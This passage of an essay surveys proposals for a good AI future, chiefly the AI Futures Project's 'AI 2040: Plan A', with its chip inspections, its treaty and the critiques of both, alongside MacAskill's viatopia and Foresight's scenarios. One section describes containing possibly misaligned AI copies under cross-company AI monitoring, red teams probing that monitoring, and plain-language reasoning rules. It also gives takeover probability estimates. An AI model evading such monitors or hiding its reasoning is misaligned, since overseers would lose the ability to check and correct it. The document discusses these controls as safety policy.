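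That question would remain even if every robot worked perfectly. Népszava reports that when Musk's interviewer suggested that sharing the wealth would mean taxing billionaires more than ever, he answered only that the state should make regular payments to people. He has also argued that robots would produce so many goods that the payments wouldn't cause inflation. Even if he is right, the goods would still belong to whoever owned the robots, so someone could accept everything Musk says about the technology and still reasonably doubt they would get a share.

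## A good future with a route to it, "AI 2040: Plan A"

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes a very rich and fairly safe world and the year-by-year decisions that would lead to it. The project is a non-profit with no AI to sell, so readers have less reason to distrust its promises than a company's. Six people wrote the plan, and Thomas Larsen, who had earlier founded an AI safety advocacy group, had the final say, according to *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide from a Japanese AI consultancy (Hamamoto, 2026).

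"AI 2040: Plan A" recommends a plan and predicts what would happen if governments followed it. Someone could accept the advice and doubt the prediction. Its authors have revised the text since July, and published accounts differ on some of the numbers.

### The course of the scenario

| Year | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2028 | AI is the biggest issue in the American presidential election |
| 2029 | America and China make a deal, declare their AI chips and stop training new models |
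| 2030 | Research restarts under shared rules |
| 2032 | The economy grows by about 50% in a year |
| 2035 | AI matches the best human experts in every field, and countries stop making it more capable |
| 2038–39 | Alignment becomes a mature science, and people begin to trust AI |
| 2040 | Governments hand some of their powers to AI and allow work towards superintelligence |

Without the deal, AI companies would have automated their own research and reached superintelligence around 2030. The American president wants to slow down but fears that China would take the lead. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains that "AI 2040: Plan A" simply assumes America chooses wisely but tries to have every other country act in its own interest. China accepts the deal because it also fears losing control of AI and because it is behind and would benefit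 from a forced tie.

At first the deal forbids all training of new models, though companies can keep running the ones they have. From 2030 research follows four principles:

- Buy time. Nobody may let AI systems improve AI at full speed. Countries set a common limit on how capable AI can be and raise it together.
- Publish the research. Everyone can see how companies train their leading models, but customers' conversations stay private.
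- Spread AI widely. Because the methods are public and nobody can race ahead, companies in many countries catch up.
- Keep progress reversible. If the deal collapses, countries lose the computing power they have added since it began.

### How each side checks the other

Training a leading AI model takes enormous numbers of specialized chips. Only a few factories make these chips, and most of the chips are kept in huge buildings that use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors can therefore count chips far more easily than they could search for software.

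Companies begin by declaring their large chip purchases and sales, and analysts from many countries compare the lists. Each government then sends inspectors to the other's data centres and fits devices that show whether anyone is training a new model. About 1% of sales still can't be traced. Satellite images reveal half of those chips, and governments offer cash and amnesty for the rest. Alexander puts the computing power that might stay hidden at 1.5%. He says the monitoring devices would take a year or two to develop. They would add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of a new data centre, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project.

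An agreement also needs a penalty for breaking it. In the scenario, America builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, where the rival's forces could easily reach them. If the deal fails, both countries lose those data centres, ideally without any deaths. "AI 2040: Plan A" calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that such exposed data centres could make a crisis worse. Nuclear deterrence works partly because each side can still retaliate after an attack, but a data centre in Mongolia can't be used to retaliate, so a false alarm might tempt either side to act first. He also objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient places instead of countries with their own wishes. Both criticisms seem right, although losing computers in a false alarm would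 be much better than losing cities.

Others doubt that China would keep its word. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog thinks China would gain by signing and cheating even if its secret project failed, because the deal would still slow America down. The AI Futures Project replies that a secret project would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. That answers the fear that cheating would win the race, but a country might still try it.

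Inspection also doesn't determine how governments should respond to the findings. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan explains in detail how governments would see each other's computers but has no real procedure for making decisions. If American officials think a new Chinese model is too dangerous to train and Chinese officials disagree, publishing the research doesn't resolve the dispute. The two governments would have to resolve many such disputes over the decade.

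### What researchers do with the extra years

Kokotajlo doesn't think three months is enough time to align a superintelligence, and he doubts that even a decade would be enough if humans worked alone. The plan is to build AI about as good as the best human experts, stop there, and have huge numbers of copies work on the problem.

Those copies might be misaligned too, so people first have to contain them. The copies work in guarded data centres, where AI systems from other companies watch everything they do. Teams of people and AI constantly try to defeat the monitoring, and engineers fix the weaknesses those teams find. The copies also have to reason in plain language. AI that reasoned in a form no human can read might be several times more efficient, but the deal removes the pressure to take that risk.

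While the AI is contained, researchers can change how they train it and see whether it becomes more honest. Kokotajlo thinks a couple of years of this could produce AI that is honest as far as anyone can tell, though perhaps not in situations nobody has tested. That AI would then look for a stronger guarantee, perhaps by designing a new kind of system that mathematicians could prove things about.

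Having AI systems guard each other has a weakness. If companies can all read each other's methods, many will probably copy the best ones, and their models may then share the same hidden fault. The openness that helps outsiders check a model could therefore make the models worse at checking each other.

In the story, the AI is trustworthy enough by 2040 for governments to give it control of the most dangerous decisions. Alexander gives the example of an AI that controls nuclear missiles and refuses to launch them for someone staging a coup, while elected leaders still make ordinary policy. People hand over so much control that they can no longer shut all the AI down. This last step gives up the reversibility that the plan had protected for ten years, so the outcome depends on the AI actually being trustworthy.

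The AI would also have to help answer hard moral questions about the long-term future. In an Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040: Plan A*, one of its authors agrees that making AI good enough at philosophy might be very difficult, and wishes they had thought about it more carefully.

### Too fast for some critics and too slow for others

People who are more worried about AI prefer what "AI 2040: Plan A" calls Plan S, in which countries stop making AI more capable for as long as necessary. The paper treats Plan S sympathetically and says it might even be better than Plan A. It recommends Plan A mainly because it predicts that a shutdown would collapse within a decade or so, with less progress on safety. But Plan A's deal also has to last more than a decade, from 2029 to 2040. It might last longer than a shutdown because it makes its members rich, though a government that expects to win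 the AI race may not care.

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that the plan could make a collapse of the deal far more dangerous. The deal slows improvements in software while countries keep adding computers. Total computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, so a race that resumed in 2040 would start with 10,000 times as much. *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes destroying the new machines, but if governments destroyed only 99% of them, about 100 times the original computing power would remain. However, the same growth makes cheating less useful. A secret project with 1.5% of the computing power of 2030 would have only 0.015% of the total once the total had grown 100-fold.

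Some critics fear instead that the plan would delay AI's benefits. Alexander replies that the world would change faster under the plan than in the fast scenario most enthusiasts imagine, with a cure for cancer by 2035 instead of 2050. He also argues against waiting much longer than the plan does, because arms agreements tend to break down and better chips will eventually let people train dangerous AI on equipment small enough to hide.

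Alexander's reply depends on AI being as close and as powerful as "AI 2040: Plan A" predicts. He admits that if AI brings only a few useful inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything. In that case the plan would have delayed some of those inventions and created an expensive inspection system for little reason.

### Growth, jobs and the dividend

The forecast of explosive growth comes from treating AI as extra workers. Kokotajlo expects the number of AI workers and robots to double once or twice a year. Suppose they start by doing as much work as 1% of the human workforce, and double twice a year:

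| Years later | Human work | AI work | Total | Growth in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | |
| 1 | 100 | 4 | 104 | 3% |
| 2 | 100 | 16 | 116 | 12% |
| 3 | 100 | 64 | 164 | 41% |
| 4 | 100 | 256 | 356 | 117% |

AI makes little difference at first and then suddenly dominates. The table assumes that output rises in proportion to the amount of work, but a factory also needs land, energy, raw materials and permission to build, and any of these could become the bottleneck.

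Hamamoto puts growth at about 50% in 2032, and 80,000 Hours gives about 85% for 2032–33. Governments then limit it to one doubling a year by selling permits for computing power and robots, because they fear what would happen if one country pulled ahead. Alexander calculates that if America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, America would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years.

According to 80,000 Hours, only 8% of Americans in the scenario have paid jobs by 2036–37. But Hamamoto, who reread the scenario in October, found employment falling from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038.

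They live on a citizen's dividend, which the government pays from the permit fees. It starts at $45,000 per adult in 2032 and reaches about $1 million a year by 2035. Alexander's account, from the day of publication, gives $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. All these sums are adjusted for inflation. Machine-made goods become very cheap, but land becomes more expensive because nobody can make more of it.

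A dividend of $1 million for each of roughly 270 million adults would total $270 trillion, about nine times the size of today's American economy. If the economy grew by half in 2032 and then doubled every year through 2035, it would be 12 times its 2031 size. The dividend would then equal between half and three quarters of the country's annual output. That is conceivable if machines do 85% of the work, as they do by then in the scenario, but their owners would have to hand over most of the income from the machines.

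James Pethokoukis, who writes about economic policy at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, seriously doubts that any realistic scenario includes 50% economic growth in one year. According to Hamamoto, he thinks 50% over five years would be extraordinary for a country as rich as America. "AI 2040: Plan A" concedes that its economic numbers are uncertain and is confident only that AI will transform the economy. The dividend depends on such rapid growth, though the inspections don't.

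Kokotajlo expects people to enjoy the wealth, including new homes that robots build for anyone who wants one. He is much less sure about everything else. He expects political parties to fall apart and re-form around new issues, and new ideologies, many of them from AI, to replace old ones. Society would change more slowly than technology because people would still think at human speed. When asked whether people would like living through it, he said it would be "very bewildering and scary", though it could turn out very well.

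### Who would hold power

The plan would prevent one company or country from controlling all the best AI. Many companies would sell similar models, and anyone could see what values their makers had trained into them. Kokotajlo compares this disclosure to the list of ingredients on food.

But the two countries that make the deal keep a lot of power. America gets 35% of the world's computing power and robots, China gets 20%, and everyone else shares the remaining 45%. Most of that share goes to countries that have nuclear weapons, data centres or chip factories. Alexander describes the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

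The money is shared even less equally. In 2032 the American government pays about 4 billion adults abroad an average of $1,200 each, according to Webull, an investment platform. People in China get nothing because their economy is booming too. By 2035 the payment abroad is $9,000. An American receives about 38 times as much as a recipient abroad in 2032 and 111 times as much in 2035. "AI 2040: Plan A" calls the low payments a concession to political reality and doesn't claim that they are fair.

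Foreigners who depend on this money can't vote for the government that pays it. Americans can, which gives them some protection, but they too would depend on a state that no longer needed their work. Kokotajlo counts this loss of influence among the dangers of AI. The dividend deals with lost income more convincingly than with lost influence.

Another reader on the AI Futures Project's blog fears that the plan would replace the risk of superintelligence with constant monitoring of all computing by two governments. The plan is narrower, since it keeps customers' use of AI private. Even so, inspectors who can find every large collection of chips would be useful to a government that later wanted to control everyone else's chips. A different reader doubts that America would leave such a dangerous technology in private hands, and is surprised that the plan doesn't consider a government takeover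 of the companies.

### What dates and numbers do for belief

*AI 2040* shows people solving the hard problems that most utopias assume are already solved, so readers can identify where the story stops being believable. One reader may accept the chip inspections but not the dividend, and another may believe everything until China signs. A picture of happy people in 2040 would give them nothing as specific to dispute.

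The steps also make the ending seem less strange, though they don't make it any more likely. A reader who would reject a world without jobs on the first page may find it easier to accept after reading how the jobs disappeared and what replaced the wages.

The plan's numbers make it easy to attack. Pethokoukis's doubts about growth have no bearing on whether inspectors can find chips, but a reader who finds a million-dollar dividend laughable may stop before reaching the inspections. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review, calls the narrative "halfway between a science fiction story and a proposed treaty". In *AI 2040: Plan A thread*, a reader suspects that much of it is too strange to persuade working politicians. The authors shared this worry and, according to Alexander, moved the question of who gets which galaxies to an epilogue to avoid putting off officials in Washington.

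In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi lists objections from opposite sides, including that the scenario confuses prediction with aspiration. He takes this as a sign that the scenario is doing something right, but it is weak evidence, since a bad plan can also be criticized from both sides. A better sign is that critics such as Davidson could find specific faults, which the authors can now try to fix. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the authors say they still have "tons of uncertainty" and invite others to study whether the plan would work.

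### Whether governments would choose it

The authors don't expect governments to adopt their plan. Hamamoto reports their estimates for the main options open to America. The two middle columns give estimates by one author, Eli Lifland, which assume America tries the plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range across five authors.

| Plan | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
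|---|---|---|---|
| A: slow down together with China | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage Chinese AI and spend the extra time on safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through American regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, but he is confident that Plan A is much better than the plans below it. 80,000 Hours gives the authors' range for Plan A as slightly higher, at 5–20%. Lawfare mentions that Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate.

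On these numbers, the chance that the world adopts Plan A and gets a great future from it is about 1–6%. The plan could still be worth promoting. If campaigners could move one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A, they would add about a third of a point to the chance of a great future. But the same effort could achieve more elsewhere, for example by making Plan C+ more likely.

The table also shows that avoiding a takeover doesn't guarantee a great future. Under Plan A, the first is 30 percentage points more likely than the second, which leaves room for dictatorship, war or a merely acceptable future. Kokotajlo still sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives, but thinks every alternative is worse.

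In August 2026 the authors changed their minds about where to start, and they now think America might regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. One proposal would let companies automate AI research only with models at least nine months old. They expect this to slow China too, because Chinese companies learn a lot from American models. Starting this way would also let America act before reaching an agreement with China, though American politicians would have to believe that China would slow down.

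### The plan and the events of 2026

The scenario assumes that frightening incidents will make leaders willing to slow down. The attack on Hugging Face gives this some support. OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack and again in September, and it has shelved the October release of a new model that didn't reliably stay within its authorized limits (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have also asked the American government to support an international effort to control the pace of AI development.

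But a company that pauses by itself can start again whenever it likes, and its rivals don't have to stop. "AI 2040: Plan A" bases its plan on the expectation that such pauses will be too short, and nothing in 2026 has proved that expectation wrong.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Outside auditors would be a small step towards the openness the plan requires, but the accord is voluntary and sets no limit on how capable AI can become. On the same day, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, which is hard to reconcile with how the scenario portrays the president.

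Relations between the United States and China have moved a little closer to the scenario. On 25 September the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue about superintelligence, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments are discussing superintelligence three years earlier than they do in the scenario. But they have not agreed to declare their chips, admit inspectors or stop any training, which are the parts of the scenario's deal that would slow AI down.

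Timing may be a bigger problem than politics. In the scenario, the deal depends on a president who takes office in January 2029. Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that he sees about a 50% chance that AI companies will automate all AI research by the end of 2028. If they do, the race the plan was supposed to prevent will have started before that president takes office. He asked the senators to act sooner, by making the companies more open and by cutting the share of their computing power that goes to AI research from about half to roughly 10%.

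## Setting aims without a blueprint

*AI 2040: Plan A* describes its good future year by year. Other writers doubt that anyone knows enough to do that, and look for aims that would still make sense if most predictions about AI turned out wrong. They also want to avoid the older danger that people who are sure what a perfect society looks like will hurt anyone who stands in its way.

### Popper and Berlin on why utopias turn violent

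The philosopher Karl Popper, who left Austria shortly before the Nazis took over, described that danger in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) and in a lecture, *Utopia and Violence* (1947). His argument runs roughly like this:

1. A utopian has to choose the ideal society before doing anything else, because an action counts as good only if it leads there.
2. Science can show how to reach a goal but not which ultimate goal is right, so evidence can't settle a dispute between people with different ideals.
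3. Building the ideal society takes decades, and if people change their minds halfway, the early sacrifices were for nothing.
4. The utopian therefore has to suppress criticism and rival ideals, by force if persuasion fails.

Popper instead recommended "piecemeal engineering", in which governments identify the worst existing evils, deal with them one at a time, and check whether each reform has worked. People with very different ideals can usually agree that hunger is bad, which fits what Karnofsky found in his survey.

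Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas who saw the Russian Revolution as a child, argued that good things conflict. More liberty can mean less equality, and mercy can get in the way of justice. No society could have all of them in full, however clever its designers. Berlin also explained why believers in a perfect society can be so ruthless. If they think it would make everyone happy for ever, they can justify almost any number of deaths to reach it, even though the deaths are real and the happy society may never arrive.

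These arguments work best against someone who wants to impose one ideal on everybody, so most of them don't apply to Nozick's framework of voluntary communities. AI increases the danger because it could help a ruler impose an ideal and keep it in place. It also makes Popper's remedy harder to use, because changes may come too fast for anyone to check their results.

### Cave's pragmatic utopianism

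Cave (2026) argues in *Principles for a New Utopianism* that averting apocalypse isn't enough and that people also need visions of utopia. The essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. Cave thinks that if AGI is going to transform society, people must decide which transformations they want. He draws lessons from the turmoil of the twentieth century and proposes a "pragmatic utopianism" of humility and hope, in which AGI would help establish the conditions for human flourishing.

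Providing the conditions for a good life is a more modest aim than designing the life itself. People can use food, schooling and free time in very different ways, so a government could supply enough of all three without choosing an ideal life for anyone. It would still face some choices of the kind Berlin described, such as how much to tax one person to pay for another's free time.

Humility is a fair answer to Popper, because planners who think they may be wrong have a reason to welcome criticism and avoid steps they can't reverse. That would rule out any single, permanent design for society. Hope corrects a weakness in Popper's own method, which gives people no reason to attempt anything unless somebody is suffering without it. By that standard, there was no reason to build the Hubble Space Telescope, since nobody was suffering without it.

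But hope and humility can conflict. Suppose scientists could alter an embryo's genes so that the child would rarely feel depressed. Hope is a reason to try it, and humility is a reason to wait, perhaps for generations. A pragmatist would judge by results, but nobody would have them until many such children had grown up.

Cave is academic director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, but his publisher is the DeepMind Institute, which belongs to Google DeepMind and promises "Bold, well-evidenced thinking on AGI from the lab that pioneered the field." A company trying to build AGI would rather have people discuss what to do with it than whether to build it. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, helped write the institute's introduction and has a less humble vision than Cave's. Wilkins (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize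 the Galaxy"*, reports him saying that AGI would let people colonize the galaxy from 2030. Cave isn't responsible for that claim, but it shows how differently people writing for the same institute can imagine utopia.

### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays for Forethought, starts from a different worry. He thinks humanity might avoid every catastrophe and still end up with a future far worse than it could have had. He separates two quantities:

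expected value of the future = chance of survival × value of the future if humanity survives

Survival here means avoiding extinction, permanent disempowerment and anything else that would destroy nearly all of the future's value. The second quantity, which he calls flourishing, is a percentage of the value of the best future humanity could realistically reach.

MacAskill's own estimates are close to an 80% chance of survival and, given survival, a future worth 10% of the best one. Multiplying them gives an expected value of 8% of the best future. Removing every risk to survival would raise that to 10%, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large. Raising the value of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

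This doesn't mean people should stop trying to prevent extinction. A problem can be huge without anyone knowing how to reduce it, and MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his own approach. He therefore claims only that work on flourishing is about as important as work on survival. In the discussion of *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, someone defending the research admits that it is still unclear how much anyone can do.

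The 10% figure also sounds absurdly low if the survivors are rich and happy. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, try to justify such numbers. They use "eutopia", from the Greek for "good place", to mean a future with at least 90% of the value of the best feasible one. They then describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live almost exactly as they like, there is no war, nature has recovered, and few animals suffer.

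Moorhouse and MacAskill think a world like that could still have a terrible flaw that its people don't notice. They might own billions of conscious digital minds. They might ban the most valuable experiences, much as most countries now ban most recreational drugs. Or they might fill the world with blissful beings who have no friends and learn nothing, which would be a triumph if only pleasure matters but a disaster if friendship and knowledge matter too. History gives this fear some support, since many societies accepted slavery without seeing that it was wrong.

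### An average or a product

How much one flaw matters depends on how the parts of a good future combine. Suppose those parts are happiness, freedom, variety, fairness, and the treatment of digital minds. If the future's value is the average of its scores on all five, a bad score on one is a moderate loss, but if its value is the product of the scores, one score near zero can remove almost all of it.

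| Scores on the five factors | Value if it is the average | Value if it is the product |
|---|---|---|
| 80% on all five | 80% | 33% |
| 90% on all five | 90% | 59% |
| 100% on four and 10% on one | 82% | 10% |

What people should work on depends on which model is right. If value is an average, raising any factor by ten percentage points adds two points to the total, so people can work on whichever factor is easiest to raise. If value is a product, they should look for the weakest factor. In the last row, where only the weak factor can be improved, raising it from 10% to 20% would double the value of the future.

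The choice of model also changes how flourishing compares with survival. For the first row, with an 80% chance of survival, removing every risk adds 16 points on the average model, and so does removing every flaw. On the product model, removing every flaw adds about 54 points and removing every risk adds about 7.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider what happens if each of five factors gets a random score between 0 and 100%. If a future's value is the average of these scores, its expected value is 50% of the maximum, and half of all such futures would reach at least that level. If its value is the product of the scores, the expected value is about 3%, and only about one in 1,300 futures would reach at least half of the maximum, so people could hardly expect to reach a great future by luck.

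They defend the product model with two examples. A future of free and happy clones seems far from ideal, even though it scores well on freedom and happiness. Someone whose life is going very well except for severe depression or chronic pain may be closer to an average life than to an exceptional one. But an average life is still well worth living, so the second example suggests that one bad factor can remove much of the others' value, while their argument needs it to remove nearly all.

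The numbers also depend on choices that nobody can check. Splitting one of the five factors into two, each at 80%, lowers the product from 33% to 26% without changing anything about the future. And the factors may not be independent, because a society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably also be fairer to people. If all five factors always had the same score, the expected product would be 17% instead of 3%. That is still low, but society would then have a single problem to solve instead of five separate ones.

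### Moral views that are hard to satisfy

Moorhouse and MacAskill's second argument is about how much more value a bigger future could hold. Some people think that twice as many happy lives are twice as good. On that view, a perfect society throughout the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what is possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are close enough for humanity to affect. A peaceful, happy solar system would achieve much less.

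Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a mostly great future is hard to achieve even on most versions of the view that value has a ceiling. Most people probably hold such a view, and think a wonderful solar system gets fairly close to the ceiling. If good things have a ceiling but bad things don't, the bad things in an enormous civilization, however rare, can outweigh the good. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that one part in 10^22 of bad things, about one star system's worth, could be enough to keep the future from being mostly great.

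Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the ceiling avoids this result. But then, if the good and the bad elsewhere were exactly balanced, one extra happy star system could turn a future as bad as extinction into a nearly ideal one. That is odd, but it may be less odd than letting one unhappy star system spoil 10^22 happy ones.

These claims depend heavily on the meaning of "value", which Moorhouse and MacAskill define using gambles. Eutopia is more than twice as good as some other future if an even chance of eutopia or extinction would be better than that other future for certain. If they are right that eutopia is a narrow target, a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction would be better than many futures that seem wonderful. They admit that this isn't obvious, and add that it might still be wrong to take the gamble on other people's behalf.

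Many people will think the gamble is both the worse option and wrong to take, which gives them a reason to reject the argument. Berlin would also have worried that a future billions of times better than ours could make present deaths seem unimportant. MacAskill tries to avoid that conclusion by saying people shouldn't maximize the good by any means necessary. He also says committing now to one vision of the best future would be a great mistake.

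Moorhouse adds another qualification in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, where he warns that giving a future a tiny percentage makes it sound barren. Nobody would call today's world with all its pain removed barren, yet even that world might score that low.

### Viatopia

If only a narrow range of futures is near-best and nobody knows which ones, it makes little sense to aim for a specific one. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes aiming instead for a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares this to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but can see that a good education will help.

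MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes wealth, scientific knowledge, very little risk of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid wars and gain from trade. Its people would keep many possible futures open, and would reflect on their values and debate them in ways that let better arguments win over time. The "long reflection", an earlier idea from MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord, is one possible version. In it, humanity makes itself safe and then takes its time to work out what a good life is.

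MacAskill contrasts this with utopianism, which picks a final destination, and with Popper's piecemeal engineering. MacAskill thinks the piecemeal approach can't cope with superintelligence because too many huge problems would arrive at once. Solving the most urgent problem first doesn't help when two problems seem urgent and may require opposite policies. For example, a government may have to speed AI up to cure disease quickly, but slow it down to gain time to grow wiser.

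In the comments on *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, a copy of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objected that markets might already be the best route to viatopia, provided that governments prevent monopolies and tax harmful side effects. Another replied that even a perfect market guarantees only that nobody can gain without somebody else losing. That condition holds even if one person has 99 loaves and another has one, because moving any loaf leaves somebody with less. The first reader agreed that getting from there to a fair distribution takes redistribution.

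The first reader also asked for examples in which viatopia and piecemeal reform would recommend different actions. This is a good question, because reformers already want nearly everything on MacAskill's list of social goods. Charbel Raphael would combine the two approaches, with local experiments, a budget for urgent problems, and viatopia as a shared culture. He thinks the shared culture will be the hard part, since shared values usually come from history rather than design.

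Two aims on MacAskill's list also conflict, because he wants viatopia to keep many futures open but to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it. A religious movement that wanted to end the debate and make everyone live by its rules could not do so. Most people would be glad of this, but it means that viatopia favors some visions of the future over others.

### Two futures side by side

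Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* (August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning positive futures with technology*) takes a more concrete approach. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers interviewed researchers and technologists and wrote two scenarios that run to 2035. Foresight's *Two new AI futures mapped out* describes the scenarios as starting points for criticism, "not predictions or endorsements".

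In the Tool AI scenario, people build powerful but controllable systems, many of them for narrow purposes, and avoid AI that acts on its own. The scenario is a way to explore how many of the benefits people expect from AGI could come from tools like these. In it, national and regional funds own shares in AI infrastructure and robots and pay dividends to citizens.

The other scenario is called d/acc, short for decentralized, democratic and defensive acceleration. In it, many separate communities drive progress and prioritize technology that protects people. For example, local power grids can keep running when the main grid fails, and local farms supplement the large ones. One drawback noted in the scenario is that rich communities could afford better protection than poor ones.

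Because these futures are specific, readers can find faults in them. One commenter on the Foresight Institute's announcement objected that batteries cost too much to store several days' power and that growing food under artificial light is very inefficient. The forecasting site Metaculus hosts questions about milestones in both scenarios, so people can also see whether the world is moving towards either. Such questions would be hard to write about humility or viatopia.

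Describing two futures also makes it harder to mistake one of them for a plan that everyone must follow, which reduces but doesn't remove a problem Karnofsky noticed in utopias. In June 2026 the Foresight Institute's *A day in your life in 2035* presented a short film about an AI auditor in a world where AI has gone well. One viewer mostly saw loneliness. The auditor meets her friends online and passes nobody on her commute, and the schoolchildren each have a screen. The makers could add more people, but another viewer might then want more solitude.

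Nearly every expert interviewed for the project preferred Tool AI, at least for the near term. The same commenter found this surprising, because only one of 39 people in his own poll on the forum had voted to ban AI agents. A reply from the project said that people seemed to like Tool AI as an interim stage, since society could still develop AGI later, when it was better prepared. On this reading, Tool AI is one possible route to viatopia.

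A rule against agents would need an authority that can stop people from building them, because a company that gave up agents on its own would lose customers to its rivals. Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025) discusses combining the two pathways, which might help with defence, but decentralization makes such a rule harder to enforce.

### A test case in space

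A company might ask for permission to send self-copying machines to the asteroids and then to other stars, and to own whatever they reach. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space, but American law has let companies own what they extract there since 2015. Hassabis's date of 2030 is probably much too early, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think AI could make space settlement possible within years or decades. They also think the first wave of settlers might permanently control almost everything humanity could ever use, perhaps because star systems are easier to defend than to attack.

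A strict follower of piecemeal reform would leave the question until it caused trouble, and by then the machines might be beyond recall. But Popper valued small steps because people can correct them, so he would have had reason to refuse a claim that nobody could undo. Cave's humility is also a reason to refuse it, while his hope is a reason to go eventually. Neither view settles what an official should do about a twenty-year mining lease.

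Viatopia is more helpful. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about who governs space and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary. An official could turn that into answers to particular requests:

| Request | Can people undo it later? | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mine one asteroid on a twenty-year lease | Not entirely, but a great many asteroids remain | Yes |
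| Lease most of the asteroid belt to one company | Only on paper, because the company may become too powerful to evict | No |
| Send self-copying machines to another star | No | Not yet |
| Ban settlement for ever | Not if the ban works | No |

Waiting suits people with opposite ideals. Some environmentalists want most of space to stay untouched, while others think an empty planet is a wasted one, and a delay of a few decades leaves both options open. We would also lose very little by waiting, because the galaxies that the expansion of the universe carries out of reach each year are a tiny share of the total.

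*AI Pathways* gives less direct guidance. Its Tool AI scenario would avoid machines that copy themselves and run an industry unsupervised, so it would postpone the problem. In a d/acc world, many groups could share the resources, but any one of them might launch first, and good defensive technology would help it keep what it took.

Somebody eventually has to divide up the resources. Giving them to whoever arrives first could leave a few owners with nearly everything. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that equal shares for everyone alive have drawbacks too, since some people would have no use for a share and others might do harm with it. MacAskill would leave the decision to careful collective reflection, but people would first have to agree on who takes part, whether digital minds can vote, and when they have reflected enough.

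Even the delay requires decisions that viatopia can't settle. Every country able to launch would have to accept it, or those that waited would lose to the first that didn't. The AI Futures Project's supplements to "Plan A" include a plan for governing space, and Plan A's inspectors and penalties might make a promise to wait easier to believe. But an authority strong enough to stop every launch might also be strong enough to become a lasting dictatorship.

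The delay would also need a rule for ending. A single country can end the delay if it lapses after twenty years unless every country renews it, or make it permanent if it continues until every country agrees to lift it. Wanting to keep options open doesn't help in choosing between these rules, because each lets one country close off an option that the others want to keep.
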